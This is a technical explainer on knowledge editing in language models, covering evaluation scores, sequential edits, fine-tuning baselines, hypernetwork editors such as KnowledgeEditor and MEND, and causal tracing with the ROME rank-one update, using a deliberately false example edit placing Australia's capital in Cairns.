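# Knowledge editing in language models: benchmarks, sequential edits and in-context edits

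## What a knowledge edit is and how it is scored

Knowledge editing means changing a single fact that a language model relies on while leaving the rest of its behaviour alone. A language model continues text by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picking one, and repeating. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that its developers set by training it on a very large body of text. The weights stay fixed after training, but some facts the model learned become outdated, and others were wrong from the start. Retraining the model to change one fact is expensive. Ordinary further training on the new fact is cheaper, but it changes the weights without constraint, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, warn that the model can lose valuable knowledge as a result. Mazzia, Pedrani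 and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks*, trace knowledge editing to 2020, when Sinitsin and colleagues set out to correct a network's mistake on one example without disturbing its output on the others.

### Answers from the weights and answers from the prompt

When the prompt (the model's input text) only asks for the capital of France, the model has to get "Paris" from its weights. Researchers call such knowledge parametric. If the prompt also includes a sentence about the capital before the question, the model can draw on that sentence too. The two sources can conflict. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives the example of a question that follows the line "The capital of France is London".

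Language models sometimes answer from the text in their prompt and sometimes from what they learned in training. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) cites studies in which models often ignore a text that contradicts what they learned. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites 2024 experiments with the opposite result. In one, an irrelevant passage made six models drop an answer they otherwise gave in over 60% of cases. In another, models followed fluent false evidence 96% of the time. Those models are old now, but *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) reports that responses still shift with the stated authority of the claim in the prompt.

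Both kinds of answer pass through the same machinery. Large language models are mostly transformers, which hold a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and update it through a stack of layers. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write one layer's work as a sum:

$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$$

Here $h$ is the token's vector, $a$ is what attention adds at layer $l$, and $m$ is what the feed-forward part adds. Attention moves information between tokens by adding a sum of the earlier tokens' contents, weighted by their relevance to the current token, so it is the obvious route for a fact stated in the prompt. The feed-forward part processes each token's vector separately. Its first weight matrix responds to patterns in the vector and its second adds something for each pattern found, so many researchers treat it as a memory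 with keys and values. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that researchers dispute whether it really "stores" facts.

### What changes in an edit

Researchers write a fact as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object. An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object, $(s, r, o \rightarrow o^*)$. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of changing Barack Obama's birthplace from Hawaii to Kenya. The rest of this section uses an invented edit, (Australia, capital, Canberra → Cairns).

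That edit is false, as is common in this literature. The same notation covers three kinds of edit. A correction replaces a wrong object with the right one. An update adds a recent fact, for which the model may have no object or an outdated one. A counterfactual edit installs a falsehood on purpose, so that success cannot come from what the model already knew. Zhang and colleagues add a fourth kind, erasure, after which the model should stop giving the answer. Recent facts are hard to use as tests because they go out of date. One of the collections that Zhang and colleagues use consists of facts added to Wikidata after July 2022, which a model trained in 2026 may already have learned.

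An edit's success rate means little without the unedited model's rate, which can be above zero even when the target answers are false. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, tested an unedited Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters on the new answers in two test sets, and it scored 0.20 on one and 0.33 on the other. Part of these scores probably comes from teacher forcing, which gives the model the earlier words of the target answer when scoring its prediction of each next word.

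### Where an edit can live

Surveys divide editing methods into three or four families, but the boundaries vary between surveys. To understand what an edit does to a model, it helps most to group methods by where they put the new fact.

An editor can compute a change to some of the model's weights, after which the model should answer "Cairns" without a reminder in the prompt. This adds no computation when someone asks a question. The drawbacks are that the change may affect the many other facts that depend on the same weights, and that the person editing needs access to the weights, which rules out models that a company offers only through an interface.

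The new fact can be stored in an added memory as text, vectors or a few extra trained parameters, leaving the original weights unchanged. When a question arrives, a matching step checks whether a stored edit is relevant. If none is, the original model answers as before. This method therefore depends on accurate matching. For example, a question about "the seat of the Australian parliament" has to trigger the stored edit about Australia, while a question about Austria must not.

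An edit can also go into the prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested the simplest version, which puts a line beginning "Imagine that", followed by the new fact, before the question. This needs no access to the weights, and the edit lasts only as long as the line stays in the prompt. However, it works only if the model follows the line, which also appears before unrelated questions. Some systems combine this with a memory, where they store edits and from which they paste the relevant one into the prompt.

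### The four scores

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, set out four scores: reliability, generalization, locality and portability. Later papers commonly report the first three, but Ren and colleagues point out that many leave out portability. Write $f$ for the original model and $f'$ for the edited one. $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the statement inside the braces is true and 0 otherwise, so each score is the share of questions passed.

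$$\text{Reliability} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(x,\,y^*)\in E}\mathbf{1}\{f'(x)=y^*\}$$

$$\text{Generalization} = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{(x,\,y^*)\in N}\mathbf{1}\{f'(x)=y^*\}$$

$$\text{Locality} = \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{x\in O}\mathbf{1}\{f'(x)=f(x)\}$$

$$\text{Portability} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(x,\,y^*)\in P}\mathbf{1}\{f'(x)=y^*\}$$

The set $E$ holds the prompts used for the edits, $N$ holds paraphrases of them, $O$ holds unrelated questions, and $P$ holds questions whose answers follow from the new fact. Three of the formulas differ only in which set of questions they use. The fourth, locality, compares the edited model's answers with the original model's answers rather than with the correct answers.

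Suppose someone edits a model to say that Australia's capital is Cairns, then asks it eleven questions. An answer to a locality question is scored as correct if it matches the model's answer before the edit.

| Score | Question | Answer that counts | Edited model's answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The capital of Australia is | Cairns | Cairns | 1 |
| Generalization | Which city is Australia's capital? | Cairns | Cairns | 1 |
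| Generalization | Name the capital city of Australia. | Cairns | Cairns | 1 |
| Generalization | A visitor to Australia's capital arrives in | Cairns | Sydney | 0 |
| Locality | What is the capital of New Zealand? | Wellington | Wellington | 1 |
| Locality | What is the largest city in Australia? | Sydney | Cairns | 0 |
| Locality | What currency does Australia use? | Dollar | Dollar | 1 |
| Locality | What is the capital of Kazakhstan? | Almaty | Almaty | 1 |
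| Portability | What is the capital of the Commonwealth of Australia? | Cairns | Cairns | 1 |
| Portability | In which state is the capital of Australia? | Queensland | None, it is in a territory | 0 |
| Portability | Cairns is the capital of which country? | Australia | None | 0 |

Reliability is 1/1 (1.00), generalization is 2/3 (0.67), locality is 3/4 (0.75), and portability is 1/3 (0.33). The Kazakhstan row counts as correct for locality because the edited model gives the same wrong answer as the original model. If the edit had changed that answer to the true capital, Astana, locality would have been lower.

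The failed paraphrase is a more serious problem for a weight edit than the score reflects, because the model now gives different answers to different wordings of the same question. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) calls this intra-memory conflict, one type of knowledge conflict.

Yao and colleagues introduced portability because the paraphrases in earlier tests often changed only a word or two. The three portability rows follow their three types: another name for the subject, a fact one step away from the edited one, and the relation in reverse. In their example, an edit changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to the University of Michigan, and a follow-up question asks for the city where he lived as a student. The answer should change from Dublin to Ann Arbor. They kept such a question only if the model could already supply the linking fact, here that the University of Michigan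 is in Ann Arbor, because otherwise a wrong answer might reflect that missing fact rather than a failed edit.

Zhang and colleagues first describe an ideal edit as one that changes the target fact and leaves every other fact as it was. Taken literally, that rules out portability, since the state in which Australia's capital lies is another fact. In practice, whoever builds the test decides which facts belong in $P$ and which in $O$. The full set of facts that must change or must stay, the edit's ripple effect, has no obvious boundary. After the edit, the Australian parliament should probably sit in Cairns, but the formulas don't specify this.

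Another weakness of locality is that the score can depend on which unrelated questions testers choose. They can't ask a model every unrelated question, so, as Wang and colleagues point out, they fix a sample in advance. Yao and colleagues tested T-Patcher, an editor that adds one artificial neuron per corrected mistake, on GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion parameters. T-Patcher scored 96% for locality on the ZsRE test set, which takes its unrelated questions from a separate collection, and 8% on CounterFact, which takes them from facts of the same kind as the edited one. The two sets also use different edits, so the questions may not explain the whole gap. Still, a locality score of 96% is nearly impossible to interpret without knowing what the testers asked.

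### Same scores, other names

*ROSE* (November 2026), a paper on models that take images as well as text, still uses the first three formulas, testing altered pictures as well as paraphrases. The names vary more between papers. Meng and colleagues call reliability "efficacy", generalization "paraphrase" and locality "specificity". *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) splits locality into a neighbourhood score for other subjects (New Zealand's capital, in the example) and a relation score for other facts about the same subject (Australia's currency). Zhang and colleagues combine reliability and generalization into "edit success". Over the four relevant rows of the table, edit success is 0.75, which doesn't show that the one failure was on a paraphrase.

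Papers that use another name for locality often use a different formula too. Some score answers to unrelated questions against the truth instead of against the original model's answers. By that rule, the four locality answers score 0.50, because only Wellington and the dollar are right. Mazzia and colleagues describe "drawdown", the relative loss of accuracy, where a higher number is worse. The original model got three of the four right and the edited model got two, so the drawdown is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. Meng and colleagues scored specificity on ZsRE against the truth, and the unedited GPT-2 XL model got 24%. Under the formula given above, an unedited model always scores 100%, because it is compared with itself.

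Success can also be scored more leniently. *Relation Also Knows* (2024) gives the rule commonly used for CounterFact, which counts an edit as successful if the new object has become more probable than the old one. Suppose that, for the paraphrase it completed with "Sydney", the model gave Sydney 40%, Cairns 3% and Canberra 2%. Cairns is more probable than Canberra, so the edit passes and generalization rises to 1.00, even though the model still answers "Sydney". Zhang and colleagues rejected probability comparisons for this reason and scored the model's actual answer.

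### One edit or many

The number of edits matters as much as the formula. Consider 1,000 facts. In single editing, the tester changes one fact, asks the questions, restores the original model and moves on to the next fact, so the scores describe 1,000 models with one change each. Yao and colleagues note that this was the default procedure. In batch editing, one update installs all 1,000 facts together. In sequential editing, also called lifelong editing, the edits go one after another into the same model and nobody restores anything:

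$$f_t = \text{Edit}(f_{t-1}, e_t)$$

Batch and sequential editing can be combined, for example as ten successive batches of 100 edits. How successive edits change the system depends on where they are stored. If the method puts them in an added memory, only that memory grows. If it changes the model's weights, each edit modifies weights that all the earlier ones have already altered.

After a sequence of edits, unlike after a single edit, whether an unrelated answer counts as unchanged depends on which earlier model it is compared with. Ren and colleagues compare the final model with the original one. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) defines locality against the model just before the latest edit. The second standard is much easier to meet. If every edit changed a random 1% of unrelated answers and none ever changed back, each edit would score 99%,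 but only about 37% of the original answers would survive 100 edits (0.99^100).

The formal definition in Mazzia and colleagues also excludes contradictory requests, so a sequence never includes two different answers to one prompt. This makes scoring simpler, but it leaves out the ordinary need to update the same fact more than once, since a country may change its prime minister twice in a year.

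### Two uses of editing

The first use is maintenance, which means keeping a deployed model correct without training a new one. True facts and long sequences of edits matter for this use, and a weight edit must offer some advantage over the easier option of putting the fact in the prompt.

The second is experiment. Meng and colleagues edited weights to test a hypothesis about where a model holds its facts. If they had found the right place, rewriting it should change the answer across different wordings and leave neighbouring facts unchanged, so generalization and specificity are evidence about the model's internals. Other researchers care less about where a fact is held than about how it is used, so they give the model a premise they control and observe what it does. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* does this with claims in the prompt, while controlling their wording.

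A false premise suits this second use. If a model edited to place Australia's capital in Cairns says that the capital is in Queensland, the experimenter can be fairly sure the answer came from the edit, because no sensible training text would have supplied it. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have the new fact but fail to reason from it, or the edit may have attached the word "Cairns" to only a few phrasings. Stating the fact in the prompt ensures that the premise is present, but a model told to imagine something may only be role-playing.

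## 2020–2021: Networks trained to make edits, and the first tests

The obvious way to change a fact is to train the model on it a little more, which researchers call fine-tuning. Training relies on a loss $L$, a number that is high when the model gives the wanted answer a low probability. The gradient $\nabla_W L$ lists, for every weight in a matrix $W$, how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. A fine-tuning step moves each weight a little in the opposite direction, with $\lambda$ as the step size:

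$$W \leftarrow W - \lambda\,\nabla_W L(x, y^*)$$

After a few steps, the model usually gives the new answer $y^*$ to the prompt $x$. But the formula doesn't include any other question.

Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, measured the damage. They started from BERT-Base, a model with 110 million parameters that fills in blanks in sentences, and trained it on a collection of about 34,000 facts until it got 50.5% of them right. Then they gave 32 facts new objects and trained the last layer on those alone. The model got 82.5% of the changed facts right and 1.1% of the others. Their remedy was a cap $c$ on how far any single weight could move from its original value:

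$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{x\in E} L(x;\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\theta-\theta_0\|_\infty \le c$$

With a well-chosen cap, the model got 77.8% of the changed facts and 43.4% of the unchanged ones right. The cap helped less as the number of edits grew. With 512 changed facts, accuracy on the unchanged ones was 21.1% for the best of the three layers compared.

Fine-tuning on a single fact causes milder damage, but it either changes some of the model's other answers or fails to carry the edit over to many paraphrases. In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) flipped one verdict at a time in a BERT model that judges claims true or false. Training all the layers carried the edit over to 95.6% of paraphrases, but only 87.0% of the model's other verdicts stayed the same. Training only the first layer preserved 99.4% of the other verdicts,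 but the edit reached only 42.2% of paraphrases because the model had mostly learned a new response to the claim's exact wording.

Those models are long out of date, and researchers have since revised part of the conclusion about fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that the fine-tuning baselines in many editing papers trained on each edit until the model had memorized it before moving to the next, so later edits overwrote earlier ones. Yang, Tang and colleagues instead cycled through all the edits repeatedly, as ordinary training does. On 1,000 edits to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, this raised the reliability of one fine-tuning variant from 75.3% to 99.7%, and of another from 3.8% to 90.5%. Their final method, which also restricts training to a well-chosen layer or part of one, still worked after 100,000 edits, and it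 also worked on a model with 72 billion parameters.

This makes fine-tuning a credible method again for long lists of edits, but the trade-off that De Cao and colleagues found remains for single edits, because there are no other edits to cycle through. The comparison also measured general ability on standard benchmarks rather than locality, so it can't show whether neighbouring facts stayed the same.

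### Training the model to be easy to edit

Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Editable Neural Networks*, kept the ordinary gradient steps and changed the model that receives them. During training they repeatedly made a trial edit of up to ten gradient steps, giving temporary weights $\theta'$, and then adjusted the real weights $\theta$ to lower a combined loss:

$$L_{\text{base}}(\theta) + c_{\text{edit}}\,L_{\text{edit}}(\theta') + c_{\text{loc}}\,L_{\text{loc}}(\theta,\theta')$$

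The first term keeps the model good at its normal task. The second is high if the trial edit failed, and the third is high if the edit changed the model's predictions on other inputs. One edit shifted an ordinary image classifier's error rate by 3.8 percentage points on average, compared with 1.4 points for a classifier prepared this way. Preparation left the error rate before any edit practically unchanged. On German–English translation, it roughly halved the loss of quality caused by an edit.

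This method requires training the whole model again, which changes it slightly even before the first edit. Training also takes a lot of memory, because it has to track how a change in $\theta$ affects the outcome of later gradient steps.

### KnowledgeEditor: a second network adjusts the gradient

De Cao and colleagues trained a second network, KnowledgeEditor, to compute the change to the original model's weights, without retraining that model. KnowledgeEditor is a hypernetwork, a network that produces weights for another network.

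KnowledgeEditor takes the question, the model's current answer and the new answer as one piece of text, and a small recurrent network condenses it into a single vector. Separately, the original model supplies its ordinary fine-tuning gradient for the new answer. For each weight matrix, further small networks turn the condensed vector into a mask $M$, an offset $B$ and a number $s$, which combine with the gradient:

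$$\Delta W = \sigma(s)\,\big(M \odot \nabla_W L + B\big), \qquad M = p\,q^\top,\quad B = r\,t^\top$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so the mask sets how strongly each weight responds to its gradient. The mask's entries can be negative, so the update can lower the loss even though the formula has a plus sign. The offset adds changes that the gradient doesn't contain. The scale $\sigma(s)$ lies between 0 and 1 and can switch off the change to a whole matrix.

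The mask and offset are each the product of a column vector and a row vector, which keeps the editor's output small. A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 entries, but two vectors of length 768 have only 1,536 in total. Even so, the editor for the 110-million-parameter BERT model had 54 million parameters.

To train the editor's parameters $\phi$, De Cao and colleagues applied its updates to sample edits and measured the results. The goal was a low loss on the edited question and, in some versions, its paraphrases (the set $N$), subject to a limit on how much the answers to other questions (the set $O$) could change:

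$$\min_\phi \sum_{x\in N} L(\theta';x,y^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{x\in O} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid x)\big) \le m$$

The KL divergence is zero when the original and edited models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as those probabilities diverge. In practice, the limit became a penalty whose strength adjusted during training, and the margin $m$ shrank by a fifth whenever more than 90% of validation edits succeeded. Mazzia and colleagues point out that the constraint needs some of the model's original training examples, but the editor uses them only during its own training and afterwards needs only the edit.

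The KL constraint limits changes in the model's answers, whereas Zhu and colleagues had limited changes in its weights. To compare the two, De Cao and colleagues trained the same editor with a limit on weight change. About 99% of edits still succeeded, but only 45.1% of the other verdicts stayed the same, compared with 98.1% under the KL constraint, so a small change in the weights can evidently change many answers.

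### MEND: two vectors instead of a matrix

KnowledgeEditor's networks produce a mask for the gradient but never take the gradient itself as input. In *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) wanted an editor that transforms the gradient, since it already indicates which weights matter for the answer. This is difficult because a weight matrix in a large model can have $d = 10{,}000$ rows and as many columns, so its gradient has 100 million entries. Even a linear network that took in all of them and output only two vectors of length $d$, whose product would be the edit, would need $2d^3$ parameters, or 2 trillion.

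Their editor, MEND, avoids this because the gradient has a simple structure. A layer multiplies its input vector $u$ by its weights to give $z = Wu$. The weight $W_{ij}$ affects only the output $z_i$, and it does so in proportion to $u_j$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\,u_j = \delta_i u_j, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \nabla_W L = \delta u^\top$$

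where $\delta$ records how the loss responds to each of the layer's outputs. If $u = (1, 2)$ and $\delta = (3, -1)$, for instance, the gradient has the rows $(3, 6)$ and $(-1, -2)$. For the large matrix above, two vectors with 20,000 numbers between them determine all 100 million entries.

MEND therefore feeds $u$ and $\delta$ into a small network, which returns altered versions $\tilde u$ and $\tilde\delta$. Multiplying these gives the edit:

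$$\tilde W = W - \lambda\,\tilde\delta\,\tilde u^\top$$

A text with several tokens yields one pair of vectors per token, and MEND transforms each pair separately and adds up the results. Before training, the small network returns its input unchanged, so MEND starts out as plain fine-tuning, and training then changes how it edits. Without this starting point, the share of successful edits on a small text generator fell from 86% to 27%.

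The method also scales because matrices of the same shape share one editor network, with small adjustments for each layer, and because the original model stays fixed while the editor trains. Keeping the model fixed avoids the second-order calculations that made the approach of Sinitsin and colleagues computationally demanding. Mitchell and colleagues could train MEND on one graphics processor in less than a day, even for a model with over 10 billion parameters.

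### Turning zsRE and FEVER into editing tests

Both papers used two datasets that other researchers had built for different purposes. Levy, Seo and colleagues created zsRE in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (2017) to train systems that find facts in a text. Paid workers wrote question templates such as "Where did x graduate from?", and 1,192 templates covering 120 relations passed checks. Filling in names produced millions of questions. For *FEVER* (2018), Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues had annotators write claims based on Wikipedia sentences and alter them, for example by negating them or swapping a name. Other annotators labelled the resulting 185,445 claims as supported, refuted or impossible to decide.

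De Cao and colleagues removed the supporting texts, so the model had to answer from its weights, and kept only the true and false claims from FEVER. These are sample items from the version that Mitchell and colleagues used:

| | zsRE | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | Which continent is Mount Andrews on? → South America | Nepal borders France. → True |
| Paraphrase | In which continent is Mount Andrews located? | Nepal is bordered by France. |
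| Unrelated item | To which fictional work does Dennis Rickman belong in? | Belgium is made up of three regions. |

The paraphrases came from machine translation into German and back. De Cao and colleagues discarded any paraphrase that the unedited model answered differently from the original. This makes the test easier by removing wordings that the model already treated as separate questions. About 30% of zsRE items also had human paraphrases. The unrelated items were other questions or claims from the same dataset.

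The choice of new answers made the tests even easier to pass. For zsRE, De Cao and colleagues took them from the model's own runner-up answers, so an edit only had to raise the probability of an answer that the model already found likely. In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021), Hase, Kozareva and colleagues showed that correcting a model's wrong answers is harder, and concluded that earlier papers had overestimated their methods. In their tests, ordinary optimizers generally beat trained editors on single edits. For FEVER, De Cao and colleagues always flipped the model's verdict, but Mitchell and colleagues picked true or false at random. In about half of Mitchell and colleagues' edits, the target was therefore the verdict that the model already gave, so an unedited model would have scored around 0.5.

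Locality had an odd meaning on zsRE too, because most of the answers that an edit had to preserve were wrong. The question-answering model, BART-base (139 million parameters), answered only 22.1% of the questions correctly.

### What the first editors achieved

KnowledgeEditor largely avoided the trade-off seen with fine-tuning on these tests. When trained with paraphrases, it changed 98.5% of the targeted FEVER verdicts, extended the change to 95.3% of paraphrases and preserved 98.6% of other verdicts. On zsRE, the corresponding scores were 94.1%, 91.2% and 98.6%.

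The approach didn't scale, though. The table shows edit success in Mitchell and colleagues' experiments, averaged over edited prompts and paraphrases. In the Wikitext test, a model must continue a Wikipedia passage with ten specified tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Test | Fine-tuning | KnowledgeEditor | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 million | FEVER | 0.76 | 0.95 | >0.99 |
| BART-base | 139 million | zsRE | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
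| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | Wikitext | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| T5-XL | 2.8 billion | zsRE | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | Wikitext | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| T5-XXL | 11 billion | zsRE | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.89 |

Mitchell and colleagues suspect that KnowledgeEditor fails partly because it produces a single mask per matrix however long the edit is, while MEND makes a separate change for every token. On the largest model, MEND's lead over fine-tuning was only 0.02, and both methods lowered accuracy on other questions by less than 0.001.

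That small loss of accuracy is also weak evidence of how an edit affects closely related questions, because random questions are rarely related to the edit. After MEND taught a T5 model with 770 million parameters that Opel makes the Astra, the model still credited the Mustang to Ford, but it named Opel as the maker of the Ford F-150 and the Volkswagen Golf. Mitchell and colleagues blamed the random questions used in training, which were too easy to teach the editor which answers to leave unchanged.

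### Editors trained on weights that the first edit replaces

When KnowledgeEditor and MEND are trained, every trial edit starts from the original weights $\theta_0$, and the trainer discards the edited weights afterwards. This is a problem when edits are made in sequence. The second edit starts from $\theta_1$, the weights produced by the first, so the editor receives gradients from a network that was not used in its training. It also wasn't trained to preserve earlier edits.

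Tests of single edits restore the original weights $\theta_0$ each time, so they don't show how well a method works when edits accumulate. Hase and colleagues applied edits in a row and found that KnowledgeEditor "almost totally fails", while ordinary optimizers did far better. Later tests found that MEND also collapses over long sequences.

Edits can interfere with each other even when they all start from the original weights $\theta_0$. MEND can apply a batch of edits by computing each change against $\theta_0$ and adding the changes together. Mitchell and colleagues had trained the editor for batches, but on BART-base its edit success still fell from 0.98 for one edit to 0.67 for 125 at once, a drop that outdated weights can't explain.

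For sequences, Hase and colleagues trained the editor on runs of $r$ edits, so that it practised on weights it had already changed:

$$\min_\phi \sum_{i=1}^{r} \mathcal{L}(\phi; e_i, \theta_i), \qquad \theta_i = \text{Edit}_\phi(\theta_{i-1}, e_i)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ combines the losses for edit success and for changes to other answers. To keep memory use constant as the runs got longer, they treated the weights before each edit as fixed when computing updates to the editor. With this training, the editor again outperformed ordinary optimizers. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (2025) extended this approach by using reinforcement learning to train its editor, RLEdit, on whole sequences of edits, and *HiEdit* (2026) added a second network that picks the layers to change. *UltraEdit* (2025) requires no editor training.

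## 2022: Finding where a fact is stored and rewriting it

KnowledgeEditor and MEND learned how to change weights from thousands of practice edits, without any theory of where a model stores a fact. Meng and colleagues first used a technique called causal tracing to find the layers that supply a fact when the model recalls it. They then calculated a change to one of those layers with an editor called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Later locate-and-edit methods follow the same pattern. ROME worked well for single edits, but later experiments cast doubt on whether its success is evidence of where the facts were stored.

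### Causal tracing

Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, continues with "Seattle". Along the way it computes one vector for each token at each layer. To measure how much each vector matters for the answer, the experimenter runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the experimenter saves all the vectors.
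2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model loses track of the subject, and "Seattle" becomes less probable.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the experimenter puts back one saved vector, at one token and one layer. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

Write $P(o)$, $P_*(o)$ and $P_{*,h}(o)$ for the probability of the correct object in the three runs, where $h$ is the restored vector. Then

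$$\text{total effect} = P(o) - P_*(o), \qquad \text{indirect effect of } h = P_{*,h}(o) - P_*(o)$$

Suppose the noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 90% to 10%, and restoring one vector raises it to 50%. The total effect is 80 percentage points, and that vector's indirect effect is 40.

Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL gets right. The noise lowered the probability of the correct object from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring one vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half the loss. Vectors at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had large effects. This was expected because the model's prediction is computed there, but the effect at the subject was new. GPT-2 XL processes text from left to right, so its vector for "Needle" can't depend on the later words "is in downtown". The middle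 layers therefore add to that vector without any information about which fact the prompt asks for.

To separate the effects of a layer's two parts, Meng and colleagues restored only the feed-forward outputs or only the attention outputs. Restoring one layer's output made almost no difference, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

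In a further test, Meng and colleagues restored a vector while keeping the feed-forward outputs at that token frozen in their corrupted state. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers no longer helped, because it had no working feed-forward layers above it, but restoring one in higher layers still did. Freezing attention instead produced no such change. They concluded that the middle feed-forward layers receive a vector identifying the subject and add what the model has learned about it, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of those middle layers could hold any fact.

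This holds on average but not for every fact. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was in "Mitsubishi" rather than "Electric".

Results for newer models are similar on average. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found the same feed-forward site at the subject's last token in a Llama 3 and a Qwen2.5 model. They also found it in two diffusion models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right, but the effect was weaker and more spread out. The depth can vary with the kind of knowledge. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced general rules in GPT-J and found that the effect peaked in layers 2–4 for formulas and descriptions and in layers 13–15 for particular instances of the rules.

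Tracing is much less dependable for a single fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris with three differently worded prompts and got layers 16, 12 and 20. Results also depend on how the input is corrupted. Meng and colleagues used noise three times the usual spread of the token vectors, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that with slightly less noise the model can still recover the right answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared adding noise with swapping in a similar prompt and got different feed-forward results for GPT-2 XL.

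### ROME: a matrix as a store of keys and values

Meng and colleagues adopt the view that the feed-forward part is a memory, in which the long vector $k$ that enters its second matrix $W$ is a key and the output $v = Wk$ is the value stored under it. On this view, the key at the last token of "Space Needle" identifies the Space Needle, and the value contains what the model has learned about it, including its city.

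Put all the keys the layer has learned into the columns of a matrix $K$ and their values into $V$. Meng and colleagues assume that training found the $W$ with the smallest squared error $\|WK - V\|^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$WKK^\top = VK^\top$$

An edit should make the subject's key $k_*$ return a new value $v_*$ and keep the error on the old pairs as small as possible:

$$\min_{\hat W}\ \|\hat W K - V\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

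The standard way to solve this is with a Lagrange multiplier, here a vector $\Lambda$, which leads to

$$\hat W KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$$

Subtracting the equation for $W$ removes $V$. With $C = KK^\top$, what remains is $(\hat W - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^\top$, and since $C$ is symmetric,

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

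The second formula comes from requiring that $\hat W k_* = v_*$. The change to $W$ is a column vector times a row vector, which is why it is called "rank-one".

The original keys and values are unavailable, but the result requires only $C$, the uncentered covariance of the keys, which describes how often keys point in each direction. Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from 100,000 keys that the model produced when run on Wikipedia text.

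To get $k_*$, they put the subject's name after each of twenty short random texts, run the model on each result, and average the keys at the name's last token. Without the random texts, the overall score for edits fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

The target value $v_*$ takes more work, because no formula gives the vector that stands for "located in Paris". ROME finds it by gradient descent. It replaces the layer's output at the subject with a trial vector $z$ and adjusts $z$, leaving the weights alone, to minimize

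$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_{z}(o^*\mid x_j + p)\; +\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{z}(\cdot\mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid p')\big)$$

Here $p$ is the edit prompt, $x_j$ is a random text placed before it, $p'$ is a prompt of the form "Space Needle is a", and $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term. The first term makes the new object probable, and the second penalizes changes in the model's predictions about what kind of thing the subject is. The search takes at most 20 steps, and a whole edit to GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds.

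The search picks $v_*$ because it produces the new object, so success on the edit prompt is almost guaranteed and shows little. Prompts that paraphrase the edited fact or ask about neighbouring facts are a better test of the edit.

### The update by hand

In a simple example, $W$ and $C$ are both the 2-by-2 identity matrix. This $C$ corresponds to a layer that has learned two keys, (1,0) and (0,1), once each. Before the edit, the layer returns every key unchanged. The edit should make it return (0,1) for the key (1,0).

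The gap between the target and the current value is $(0,1) - (1,0) = (-1,1)$. The denominator of $\Lambda$ is 1, so $\Lambda = (-1,1)$, and

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

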